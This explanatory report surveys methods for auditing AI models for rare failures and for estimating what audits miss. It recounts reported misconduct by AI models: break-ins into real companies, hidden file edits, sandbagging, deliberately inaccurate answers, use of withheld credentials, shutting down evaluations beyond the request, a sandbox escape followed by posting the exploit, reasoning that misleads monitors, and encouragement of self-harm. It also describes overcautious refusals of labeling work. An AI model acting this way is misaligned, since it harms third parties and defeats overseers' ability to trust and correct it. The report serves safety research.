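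Across AuditBench's 56 models, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries of the top 50 Petri transcripts in addition to ordinary chat. The summaries helped the investigator identify a model that agreed with users' mistakes, raising its successes from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 of 64 to 37.

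The seeds explain much of this. Most concerned high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as the others. In half of those runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Agents with the summaries also sometimes misinterpreted accurate evidence. The summaries for one model clearly described its planted behavior, rising enthusiasm over a conversation, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

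The best tools had another model write many varied prompts for the target. One target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, so an agent could chat with it for a long time without noticing this. When a tool made the target write the *user's* messages, the target often wrote as someone who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up on this clue and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs.

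Success rates in real audits could be higher or lower than these. They could be higher because the investigator here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones easily surpass. They could be lower because it had ten guesses and knew there was something to find. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

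### The propensity bound

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained investigator models to turn a description of a behavior into prompts that bring it out. The prompts produced hallucinations 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning works poorly when the behavior is very rare, because if every prompt the investigator tries scores zero, it can't learn which ones came closest.

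Transluce's propensity bound provides a more gradual score. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that the method samples replies from a separate proposal model, which shows the behavior more readily than the target. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) restates the reward for a prompt x and a reply y from the proposal model:

reward = λ × S(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

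S is the judge's score for how well the reply shows the behavior, and λ is the weight on that score. p is the probability that the target would write the reply, and q is the probability that the proposal model would. The last two terms lower the reward for replies the target would almost never write.

On average, this reward is a lower bound on a quantity that measures how often and how strongly the target shows the behavior:

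log E_p[exp(λS)] ≥ E_q[λS + log p − log q]

E_p and E_q are averages over replies from the target and the proposal model, respectively. The inequality holds because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers never exceeds the logarithm of their average (Jensen's inequality).

Suppose S is 0 for a harmful reply and extremely negative for any other. The left side is then the log probability of a harmful reply. The target has four possible harmful replies, with probabilities of 4, 2, 1 and 1 in a million, which total 8 in a million. The proposal model writes each of them a quarter of the time. Dividing p by q gives 16, 8, 4 and 4 in a million, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios and exponentiating gives a lower bound of 6.7 in a million. If the proposal model wrote the replies in the same proportions as the target (a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth), every ratio would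 be 8 in a million and the bound would be exact. The bound would stay the same if the target had a fifth harmful reply that the proposal model never wrote, even though the true probability would be higher.

The guarantee applies only to the average. A single sample of the likeliest reply would give 16 in a million, twice the true figure.

The bound makes training possible because it rewards progress that direct sampling would miss. If a new prompt raises the probability of a harmful reply from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, the reward rises by about 4.6, even though a few hundred replies sampled from the target would almost certainly all be harmless for both prompts. Once the investigator has found good prompts, the target's own replies become useful too. A combined version calculates one reward from each model's reply, takes the larger and subtracts log 2. The result is still a lower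 bound because subtracting log 2 from a logarithm halves the underlying number, and half of the larger of two positive numbers never exceeds their average.

### Self-harm and other discoveries

Transluce used the bound to train investigators that wrote realistic prompts for Llama 3.1, Llama 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the investigators discovered previously unknown behaviors, including models that encouraged self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts. In Schwettmann's example, the investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user asking what to do, and Qwen suggested that the user injure themselves. The investigator had started from a written description of the behavior, so people had already thought of it, but they didn't know that Qwen would encourage self-harm or in what kind of conversation.

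*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a later project, shows how widespread such failures are. It elicited over 1,300 patterns of behavior in six open-weight models and published more than 175,000 transcripts. One search method used the model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, while another generated and tested large numbers of prompts. A language model then ranked the patterns by how surprising or dangerous they were.

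When a seriously ill user was worried about medical bills, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told them that suicide would help their family. A model called Inkling answered a question about cleaning tiles and then made a sexual advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma, which is strange but harmless.

When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many replies to the prompts, some behaviors appeared in 1% of replies and others appeared consistently. These rates are for chosen prompts, and Schwettmann points out that they don't show how likely the situations are in real use. If one conversation in a million resembled a prompt with a 10% failure rate, the failure would occur once in ten million conversations.

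Automated searches can also exploit mistakes in the judge's criteria. An early judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. People reviewed the transcripts over several rounds, and a language model revised the criteria until its labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

WeirdChat covers only replies to a single message. *BLOOM-WILT* extends the search to longer conversations by favoring replies that show the behavior over others the target is equally likely to give. It beat an ordinary auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of user questions that cause violations, because a question from a category is more likely to come up in real use than an exact prompt.

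### How much people decide in advance

Seeds and judging criteria limit how new a discovery can be. Anthropic added 70 seeds to Petri 2.0 and advises seed writers to draw on real incidents, other research and unlikely situations. A larger library makes surprises more likely, but each seed still reflects something a person imagined.

The auditor and target can go beyond the seed, however. Anthropic found that xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took major actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Petri already scored unrequested actions and deception separately. Noticing the combination was a modest discovery, and people made it by reading transcripts to follow up on high scores.

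### When the target recognizes a test

A target that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers can count how often its output mentions being tested, but this may miss unstated suspicions. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, therefore also showed the target an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time.

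They then tried to make the audits more convincing through critique refinement. For every auditor action, the target criticized several drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use.

| Target | Chose ordinary audit | Chose refined audit | Effect on concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
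| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Even the refined audits were usually easy to identify, perhaps partly because of their subject matter. A conversation about sabotage would look unusual next to everyday requests, however well the auditor wrote it.

Unrealistic audits can hide bad behavior or exaggerate it. Sonnet 4.6 often refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but in the refined ones it sometimes went along with harm that was part of routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behavior in the refined audits. In ordinary audits, much of its concerning behavior was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found documented wrongdoing, been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no person to contact. The refined audits never combined those conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal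 channels instead.

Making audits more realistic also uses computing power that could go toward a wider search. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount to let the auditor take 235 turns across several branches, the worst branch was more concerning than the refined audit but less realistic. They consider the wider search better for finding as much misbehavior as possible in current models, which rarely seem to game tests.

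Real materials also make audits more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. With these, targets chose the audit as more realistic 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Unrealistic materials had therefore probably not been hiding much reward hacking in that setting.

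Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code, but the auditor still invents the results of most tool calls. This gets harder as a run gets longer, because each result has to agree with all the earlier ones. If each result has a 0.5% chance of containing a visible contradiction, the chance of at least one is 14% over 30 results and 99% over 1,000. The runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems were far longer than a default Petri audit.

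Giving the auditor a detailed plan of the simulated environment can make that environment more consistent. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes 160 such audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which looked for sabotage of code. None showed serious scheming, though in one the model considered sabotage without prompting. The true rate of serious scheming in those scenarios could still be as high as 1.9% (at 95% confidence).

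### Reproducing a suspected behavior

Investigator agents are most useful when someone already has a suspicion. A strange transcript in a log may be the only one of its kind, but an investigator can recreate the situation hundreds of times, change one detail at a time and try other models. Transluce varies its discovered prompts this way to see how each feature affects the reply.

An investigator agent can start from a real incident. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Anthropic (2026) cites this as a warning sign in its report on simulations testing models from six developers for serious misbehavior. An investigator could replay the rejection with a politer maintainer, or remove the agent's ability to publish, and measure how often the agent retaliates. If the simulated agent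 never retaliates, the simulation may lack whatever provoked the original attack.

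## Checking flagged cases and estimating what was missed

A search produces a list of transcripts that might contain a failure. Someone still has to check which ones do and estimate how many failures the search missed.

### False alarms

Measuring a judge's errors requires transcripts that people have labeled. METR (2025) published MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. Only 103 of the runs are natural examples of reward hacking. METR found those through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people then reviewed each one.

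MALT also covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. METR looked for natural cases and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. This produced 1,505 transcripts. For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 other runs were harmless.

METR had judges rate the transcripts from 0 to 10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the test in October with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the best judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts.

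The sandbagging result comes from staged behavior, which METR says is often obvious. The reward hacking result comes from only 103 examples, and a judge that caught all of them could still miss up to 3% of similar cases (at 95% confidence).

METR used a 5% false-alarm rate because its staff could review about that many false alarms during an evaluation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked its reward in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks. At these rates, 2,000 such runs would contain 14 real cases and produce about 100 false alarms, which a small team can read.

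The same judge would be nearly useless for finding a rare failure in a large collection. The share of alarms that are real is

r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

where r is the share of transcripts that are bad, d is the share of those that the judge catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The table assumes a million transcripts and a judge that catches 98% of bad ones.

| Bad transcripts | False-positive rate | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
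|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 5% | 6,860 | 49,650 | 12% |
| 100 | 5% | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 98 | 100 | 49% |

With 100 bad transcripts and a 5% false-positive rate, the 98 real cases are among about 50,000 flagged transcripts. Checking them all at five minutes each would take one person just over two working years. For half the flagged transcripts to be real cases, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%, and a stricter threshold would usually also catch fewer real cases. MALT is too small to show whether a judge's false-positive rate is that low, because even a judge that flagged none of the 1,014 confirmed harmless runs could have a rate of 0.3%.

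Reading the highest scores first helps only if the real cases score higher than the false alarms. METR found that its judges rarely used the middle of the scale, so thousands of flagged transcripts could tie for the top score. A team could have a second judge check the flagged transcripts. If the two judges made unrelated mistakes, the combined false-positive rate would be 5% × 5% = 0.25%, leaving 2,500 false alarms and 96 of the 100 real cases. But judges often misjudge the same transcripts, so more false alarms would probably remain.

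People also miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. Voss describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe in which trained observers searched images for targets. They missed about 7% of the targets when targets were common and 30% or more when they were rare. At a 30% miss rate, a reviewer would overlook 29 of the 98 real cases that the judge had flagged.

### Honest failures that resemble cheating

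Many false alarms come from agents that did poor work without cheating. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to test whether judges can tell poor work from cheating. An agent had to match orders with delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing them from the list. An agent that worked through every order and got half of them wrong could also score 100%.

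The judges read 14 transcripts of attempted cheating and 35 of honest failures. With one prompt, a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With another prompt, it caught 13 but also flagged 20 honest failures. A more capable judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. That is a better balance, but 14 attempts are too few to compare the judges precisely.

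A simple program that checked for the two known tricks caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. Once a team understands an exploit well enough to write such a program, it may be more accurate than a judge and use less compute.

### Confirming a case

The reviewer should first check the original transcript for the action that the judge described. If that action is missing, the flag may still be correct. In one of Kezendirane's tests, the small judge flagged all 25 examples of an unfamiliar exploit and none of 25 similar honest runs, but its explanations described actions that had not happened. A reviewer who looked only for those actions might have dismissed all 25 exploits.

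The next check is whether the tool calls and their results match the agent's account. In a MALT transcript, an agent had to make a program run faster. It replaced the scorer's clock so that it would measure a thousandth of the real time, and called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the run 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with timers, even though the interference was visible in the code.

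For serious cases, the reviewer should also check records that the agent could not have changed, such as network logs. METR found that agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

A transcript can contain a shortcut that didn't affect the result. Kezendirane tests for this by undoing the suspected manipulation and recalculating the score. Suppose three agents each get three of six orders right and score 100%. The first made honest mistakes, the second marked three unfinished orders complete, and the third removed three orders from its list. Clearing the false completion marks or restoring the missing orders lowers the second and third agents' scores to 50%. The first agent's score stays at 100% because there is nothing to undo. A drop in the score shows that the manipulation raised it, but not whether the agent acted deliberately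 or was confused.

To find out why a model acted as it did, a team can rerun it from just before the decisive action with one fact changed. Anthropic did this with a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.7, during a security exercise, attacked a real company with almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The researchers edited the evidence the model saw and measured how often it still accessed the company's systems.

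| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Added a record showing a long-established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Added a notice from the company forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a large one. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. A reviewer who had read only the original transcript could have guessed either explanation. The percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 reruns per version, enough to establish the large differences but not the small one.

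Rerunning a transcript can also show that a good outcome was lucky. An internal Anthropic model broke into another company's systems, recognized that the company was real, and stopped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the model's stopping as a hopeful sign about newer models, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

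Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said.

These reruns are limited because the model sees its earlier misbehavior in the transcript and may continue it. Claude Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Reruns also start at the point where the model is tempted, so they don't measure how often a model reaches that point.

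### Measuring how often it happens

Estimating how often a behavior occurs requires fresh transcripts, because the ones that led to its discovery were selected for containing it. It also requires a written definition of the behavior. Zhang gave a judge a step-by-step procedure for each behavior and had it mark close calls and severe cases separately. The rates of around 2% for severe cases came from the public dataset. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% for evading monitoring and 0.1% for overselling. A rate measured in one group of users may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in another.

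Hall and Thompson conclude that judges are not yet suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behavior is. The estimate has to allow for the judge's errors:

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

If a judge catches 98% of cases, has a false-positive rate of 5% and flags 6.8% of transcripts, the true rate is about 1.9%. If its false-positive rate is really 6%, the true rate is only 0.9%. Correcting for the judge's errors this way works well for common behavior. But for a failure that occurs 100 times in a million transcripts, a tiny error in the assumed false-positive rate would shift the estimate by more than the failure's true rate, so people have to confirm the cases before counting them.

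### Anthropic's search for break-ins

Anthropic's 2026 search for break-ins shows that a careful review can miss a serious case. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during security tests that should have been isolated. It used AI agents to search 141,006 runs in which it believed this could have happened, and by July 24 it had identified three incidents.

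The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of those runs attacked the same company. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so a lack of outside complaints would have been poor evidence that nothing had happened.

In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set from runs with internet access that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest of the others. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do that didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's machine, collected credentials and read someone's personal information.

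Anthropic responded with the much wider scan described earlier, which covered about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training and subagents. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed only those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The result is reassuring about break-ins that leave such signs, because the scan covered so much. Finding the four known incidents again is limited evidence that the scan would catch others, because a scan that detected only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. The filter discarded 98% of the transcripts before Claude saw them, so Claude would not have read the transcript of any break-in without a recognizable address.

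Filtering first was still sensible. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, it would have raised 9,200 false alarms with the filter and 481,000 without it.

### When a model's reasoning misleads the monitor

Anthropic's monitor would have missed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package because the model had written that its environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

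Hiding the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor would have flagged the internal model's break-in, but probably only because that model eventually wrote that it had caused harm. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or their results. In METR's tests on MALT, hiding the reasoning had little effect on detecting reward hacking but made sandbagging harder to detect.

A team should therefore run the monitor both with and without the model's reasoning. A person should review any transcript that looks alarming only when the reasoning is removed, because the reasoning may have led the monitor to dismiss a real problem. Reviewers and summarizers should look at the model's actions before its explanation.

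### Planting known cases

The most direct way to estimate misses is to hide known failures in the collection and count how many the search finds. If readers find 45 of 50 planted transcripts, the search has caught 90% of them. Zhong and colleagues' measure, the number of actions read before the first confirmed case, can't be used to estimate this share because it stops counting at the first case. Planting failures among the transcripts that people read also measures how often tired reviewers overlook one.

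The estimate depends heavily on how realistic the planted cases are. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. A search that found 40 real cases probably missed none if its miss rate was 0.2%, but about 12 if it was 23%.

An even bigger problem is that people can plant only failures they have thought of. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini caught all ten planted examples of the two known tricks, so a test with those alone would have suggested that it missed nothing. But it caught none of 30 examples of an exploit that its instructions did not name. In that exploit, the agent added easy orders to its list to raise the completed share. For example, an agent that has finished two of four required orders can add four others, complete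 them, and raise its score from 50% to 75%. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but did not call it manipulation, even when its prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress.

A team can reduce this problem by having someone else invent the planted failures and keep them secret from the people who run the search. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest of this kind in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One group trained five models, some of which sandbagged (underperformed under certain conditions), and another group tried to identify which ones did. The searchers could not reliably tell, and they were more than 90% confident that all three honest models were sandbagging. One of the sandbagging models closely imitated a weaker model's answers, so its transcripts showed no sign of it. METR suggests that detecting real sandbagging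 may require comparing a model's performance across many tasks.

### Comparing independent methods

Two search methods can provide an estimate without planted cases. Suppose a judge finds 60 confirmed failures, a comparison between models finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The judge found 30 of the other method's 50, or 60%. If it also finds 60% of all failures, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. In general:

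estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two methods together found 80 different failures and missed an estimated 20 more. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

The calculation assumes that a failure found by one method is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both methods tend to find the obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 100 failures that neither method could find, the estimated total would still be 100.

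Anthropic's two scans illustrate the danger. The first found three incidents, the second found four, and three were on both lists, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. This estimate means very little, because both scans relied on AI reviewers to look for internet access and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents before the second scan.

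Two detection methods check each other better when they use different evidence. METR's judges failed to flag a few obvious cases of reward hacking that METR discovered in other ways. An unusual score or a line in a network log can reveal cases a judge missed because it does not depend on a language model recognizing the behavior. If the other method finds many failures that the judge did not flag, the judge is missing a lot, but finding none is weaker evidence because both methods may miss the same cases.

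### Sampling the bottom of the ranking

The remaining check is to read a random sample of the transcripts that nobody opened because the search ranked them too low. This check assumes only that the reader will recognize a failure, not that failures look a certain way.

Suppose people read 3,000 such transcripts and find no failures. If 0.1% of the unread transcripts were bad, this would happen 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. A search that caught 98 failures might therefore have found fewer than a tenth of them. Ruling out a rate above 100 in a million would take a sample of about 30,000 transcripts with no failures.

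Readers' mistakes also raise the upper limit. If they miss 30% of the failures in the transcripts they read, it goes from 1,000 in a million to about 1,400. Long transcripts also take hours to read in full, so one option is to use much more computing on each sampled transcript than was practical in the original search. At the roughly $300 per transcript that METR spent in its Hugging Face investigation, 3,000 transcripts would cost $900,000, compared with $300 million for a million.

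Even a modest sample is useful when misses are common. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without a full review. METR estimates, based on the runs people did review, that about 6% of them are mislabeled. That would be nearly 500 runs, several times the number of natural reward hacking cases in the collection, although some of the mislabeled runs may involve only mild behavior.

A team can also sample extra transcripts from just below the cutoff, where missed failures are more likely, as long as it weights the results to match the whole collection. This improves the chance of finding a missed failure but leaves fewer transcripts to sample from the very bottom of the ranking, where a failure that the judge scored as unsurprising would be.

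Sampling can find only what is in the collection. If the runs that Anthropic overlooked in July were never among the 141,006 it searched, sampling from those could not have uncovered the fourth incident. Before estimating how many cases it missed, a team should compare its list of transcripts with a separate record of every run, such as computing bills or server logs, and find out why any runs are missing.

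## Which methods have found previously unknown failures

Planted cases and random samples show how well a search ought to work. They can't show that it has ever found a real failure nobody expected. For that, the evidence is the discoveries that developers and researchers have published, and some of these look weaker once the order of events is clear. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Had anyone already described this failure in this model or benchmark?
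2. Did the method reveal it before anyone noticed it some other way?
3. Did someone confirm it by reading the original transcripts or running an experiment?
4. Did anything change as a result, such as a repaired benchmark or a new check?

The answer to the first question, whether the failure was previously unknown, depends on how broadly one defines a failure. Hardly any exploit is new if all reward hacking counts as one failure, so it is more useful to ask whether the failure was new for that model or benchmark. The fourth question, whether anyone fixed the failure, matters least because the failure is real either way. But a fix shows that the people responsible for the system took the finding seriously.

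| Type | Method and finding | Already described? | First to reveal it? | Confirmed? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New discovery | Clio's clusters: accounts working together to generate search keywords | No | Yes | Yes, by investigators | Anthropic removed the accounts |
| New discovery | Transluce's investigator agents: Qwen suggesting self-harm | Not in this model | Yes | Yes, by human reviewers | None reported |
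| New discovery | Petri: Grok 4 taking unrequested actions and then misrepresenting them | Only as two separate behaviors | Yes, with people reading | Yes, by reading | None reported |
| New discovery | Sparse-autoencoder features: duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy | No | Partly, by leading researchers to the transcripts | Yes, by text search | None reported |
| New discovery | Docent: GPT-4o's "chestnut facts" | No | Yes, after a broad question | Ten cases | None reported |
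| New but harmless | Model diffing: more tables in Gemini's answers | No | Yes | Yes, on new prompts | None reported |
| Order unclear | Scored summaries: Claude Mythos Preview getting around network restrictions | Not in this model | Unclear, since a separate test produced the same technique | Yes, by researchers | None reported |
| Partly specified | Amplification: OLMo 2 complying with a harmful request | No | Yes, but Goodfire had picked the request | Yes, later in training | None reported |
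| Fault in the test | Hodoscope: answers in Commit0's project history | Only in other benchmarks | Yes | Yes, by rerunning models | OpenHands removed the history |
| Fault in the test | Docent: packages missing from InterCode | No | Yes, with a person asking | Yes, by repairing it | Transluce installed them |
| Rediscovery | Hodoscope: exploits on SWE-bench and ImpossibleBench | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing new |
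| Planted | Perplexity differencing: behaviors in most of 76 models | Yes, by design | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Planted | TraceAegis: 132 of 140 disrupted agent runs | Yes, by design | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Two findings, the keyword accounts and the missing packages, pass all four tests without qualification. Commit0 also passes if a leak already known from other benchmarks counts as new. Of the three, only Commit0 involved misconduct by a model. The keyword accounts belonged to people abusing a service, and the missing packages were a fault in a test.

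Investigator agents have found the most new model behaviors, including the roughly 1,300 patterns in WeirdChat. The comparison favors them, though, because they can keep generating conversations, while the other methods are limited to an existing collection.

The password guessing in Claude Mythos 5.1's training is another strong candidate. It was new to Anthropic, a dedicated test confirmed it, and the company removed about half its computer-use tasks from future training as a result. But people found it by reading transcripts, and it isn't clear whether those transcripts had been selected by a ranking.

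### What internal use of Claude Mythos Preview revealed

Developers also discover failures without using these methods, or after using them and missing the failures. The most detailed example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran several searches before letting its staff use the model as an agent, then described what those searches had missed.

During the 24-hour review, a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen checks at once. An AI auditor tested the model in simulated scenarios, and security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of real prompts from Anthropic's internal coding agents. The team found no sign of coherent harmful goals, but the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic approved the model, and wide internal use began on February 24,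 2026.

A few dozen significant incidents then occurred during internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then made sure the edits would not appear in the project's history. In another, it accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method. It reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate and worked out a separate answer.

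In other incidents, the model was reckless rather than secretive. It searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access keys, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had withheld from it. It published a user's internal code on a public page. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite specific warnings to be careful.

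Anthropic credits its offline monitor, which checks transcripts after the fact, with finding some of the rarest behavior. The monitor found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. It also found that early versions of the model, when asked to find security holes in a program, occasionally inserted holes themselves and reported them as if they were already there. They did this only in isolated copies of the software.

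Complaints would have been a poor substitute for the monitor. Staff mostly reported that the final version continued with tasks when it should have waited for a person. They complained about earlier versions' dense writing and unnecessary refusals, among other things. Outside partners who tried the model reported no serious incidents. Somebody would surely have noticed the canceled evaluations, but users could not have complained about edits that the agent hid from them.

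Rarity explains much of what the review missed. If cover-ups occur in one in a million transcripts, a test that produces 100,000 ordinary transcripts has less than a 10% chance of containing one. A 95% chance would require about three million transcripts. Anthropic also found that its AI auditor struggled to simulate very long sessions on networked computers, where much of the worst behavior occurred. Restricting the model to a small group of testers limited the variety of situations, and the 24-hour deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

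This is also the clearest public case in which developers used a ranking and were still unprepared. Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking in its scored summaries of training, which raised some concern. But nobody could tell from the training tasks how the behavior would carry over to real work, and Anthropic says it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally.

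One of the worst incidents came from a test. An investigator agent, playing the part of a user, told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, and the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites, which was the real discovery because the investigator had requested the escape but nobody had asked for the posting.

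By the four tests, the internal incidents were of a known kind but more severe than any seen before. They were first discovered during monitored use, and Anthropic confirmed several by examining the model's internal activations as well as its transcripts. The company then adjusted training at several points, added targeted tests, and restricted the services through which the model had exposed confidential information.

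Anthropic also did not foresee the four break-ins into other organizations' systems from pre-release testing. Its audits had not revealed misalignment that severe, and the company looked for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own models.

### What users noticed first

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become overly obsequious. By April 27, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and it began restoring the old version the next day.

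Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem before users did, saying ahead of the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave more weight to the model's good test results than to the testers' vague warning, and launched the model.

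OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but the results were misleading. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, so the test measured success partly by the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same prompts might have worked better, because it would have shown how the answers had changed and not just how much people liked them.

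This kind of failure was already known, and people noticed this instance before any automated method did. The rollback confirmed that it was real. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over qualitative warnings even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a failure that took longer to explain. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. The team found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

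No failed test or unusual training metric had revealed the creatures, and a ranking might have missed them too. A 175% rise is a log ratio of only about 1.5 bits, and a new model can use many words more or less often than the previous one did. Comparing transcripts by personality would have made the problem obvious. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per reply, that is about 78 times as many as in the rest of ChatGPT, or 6.3 bits. But nobody had a reason to make that comparison until the problem became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

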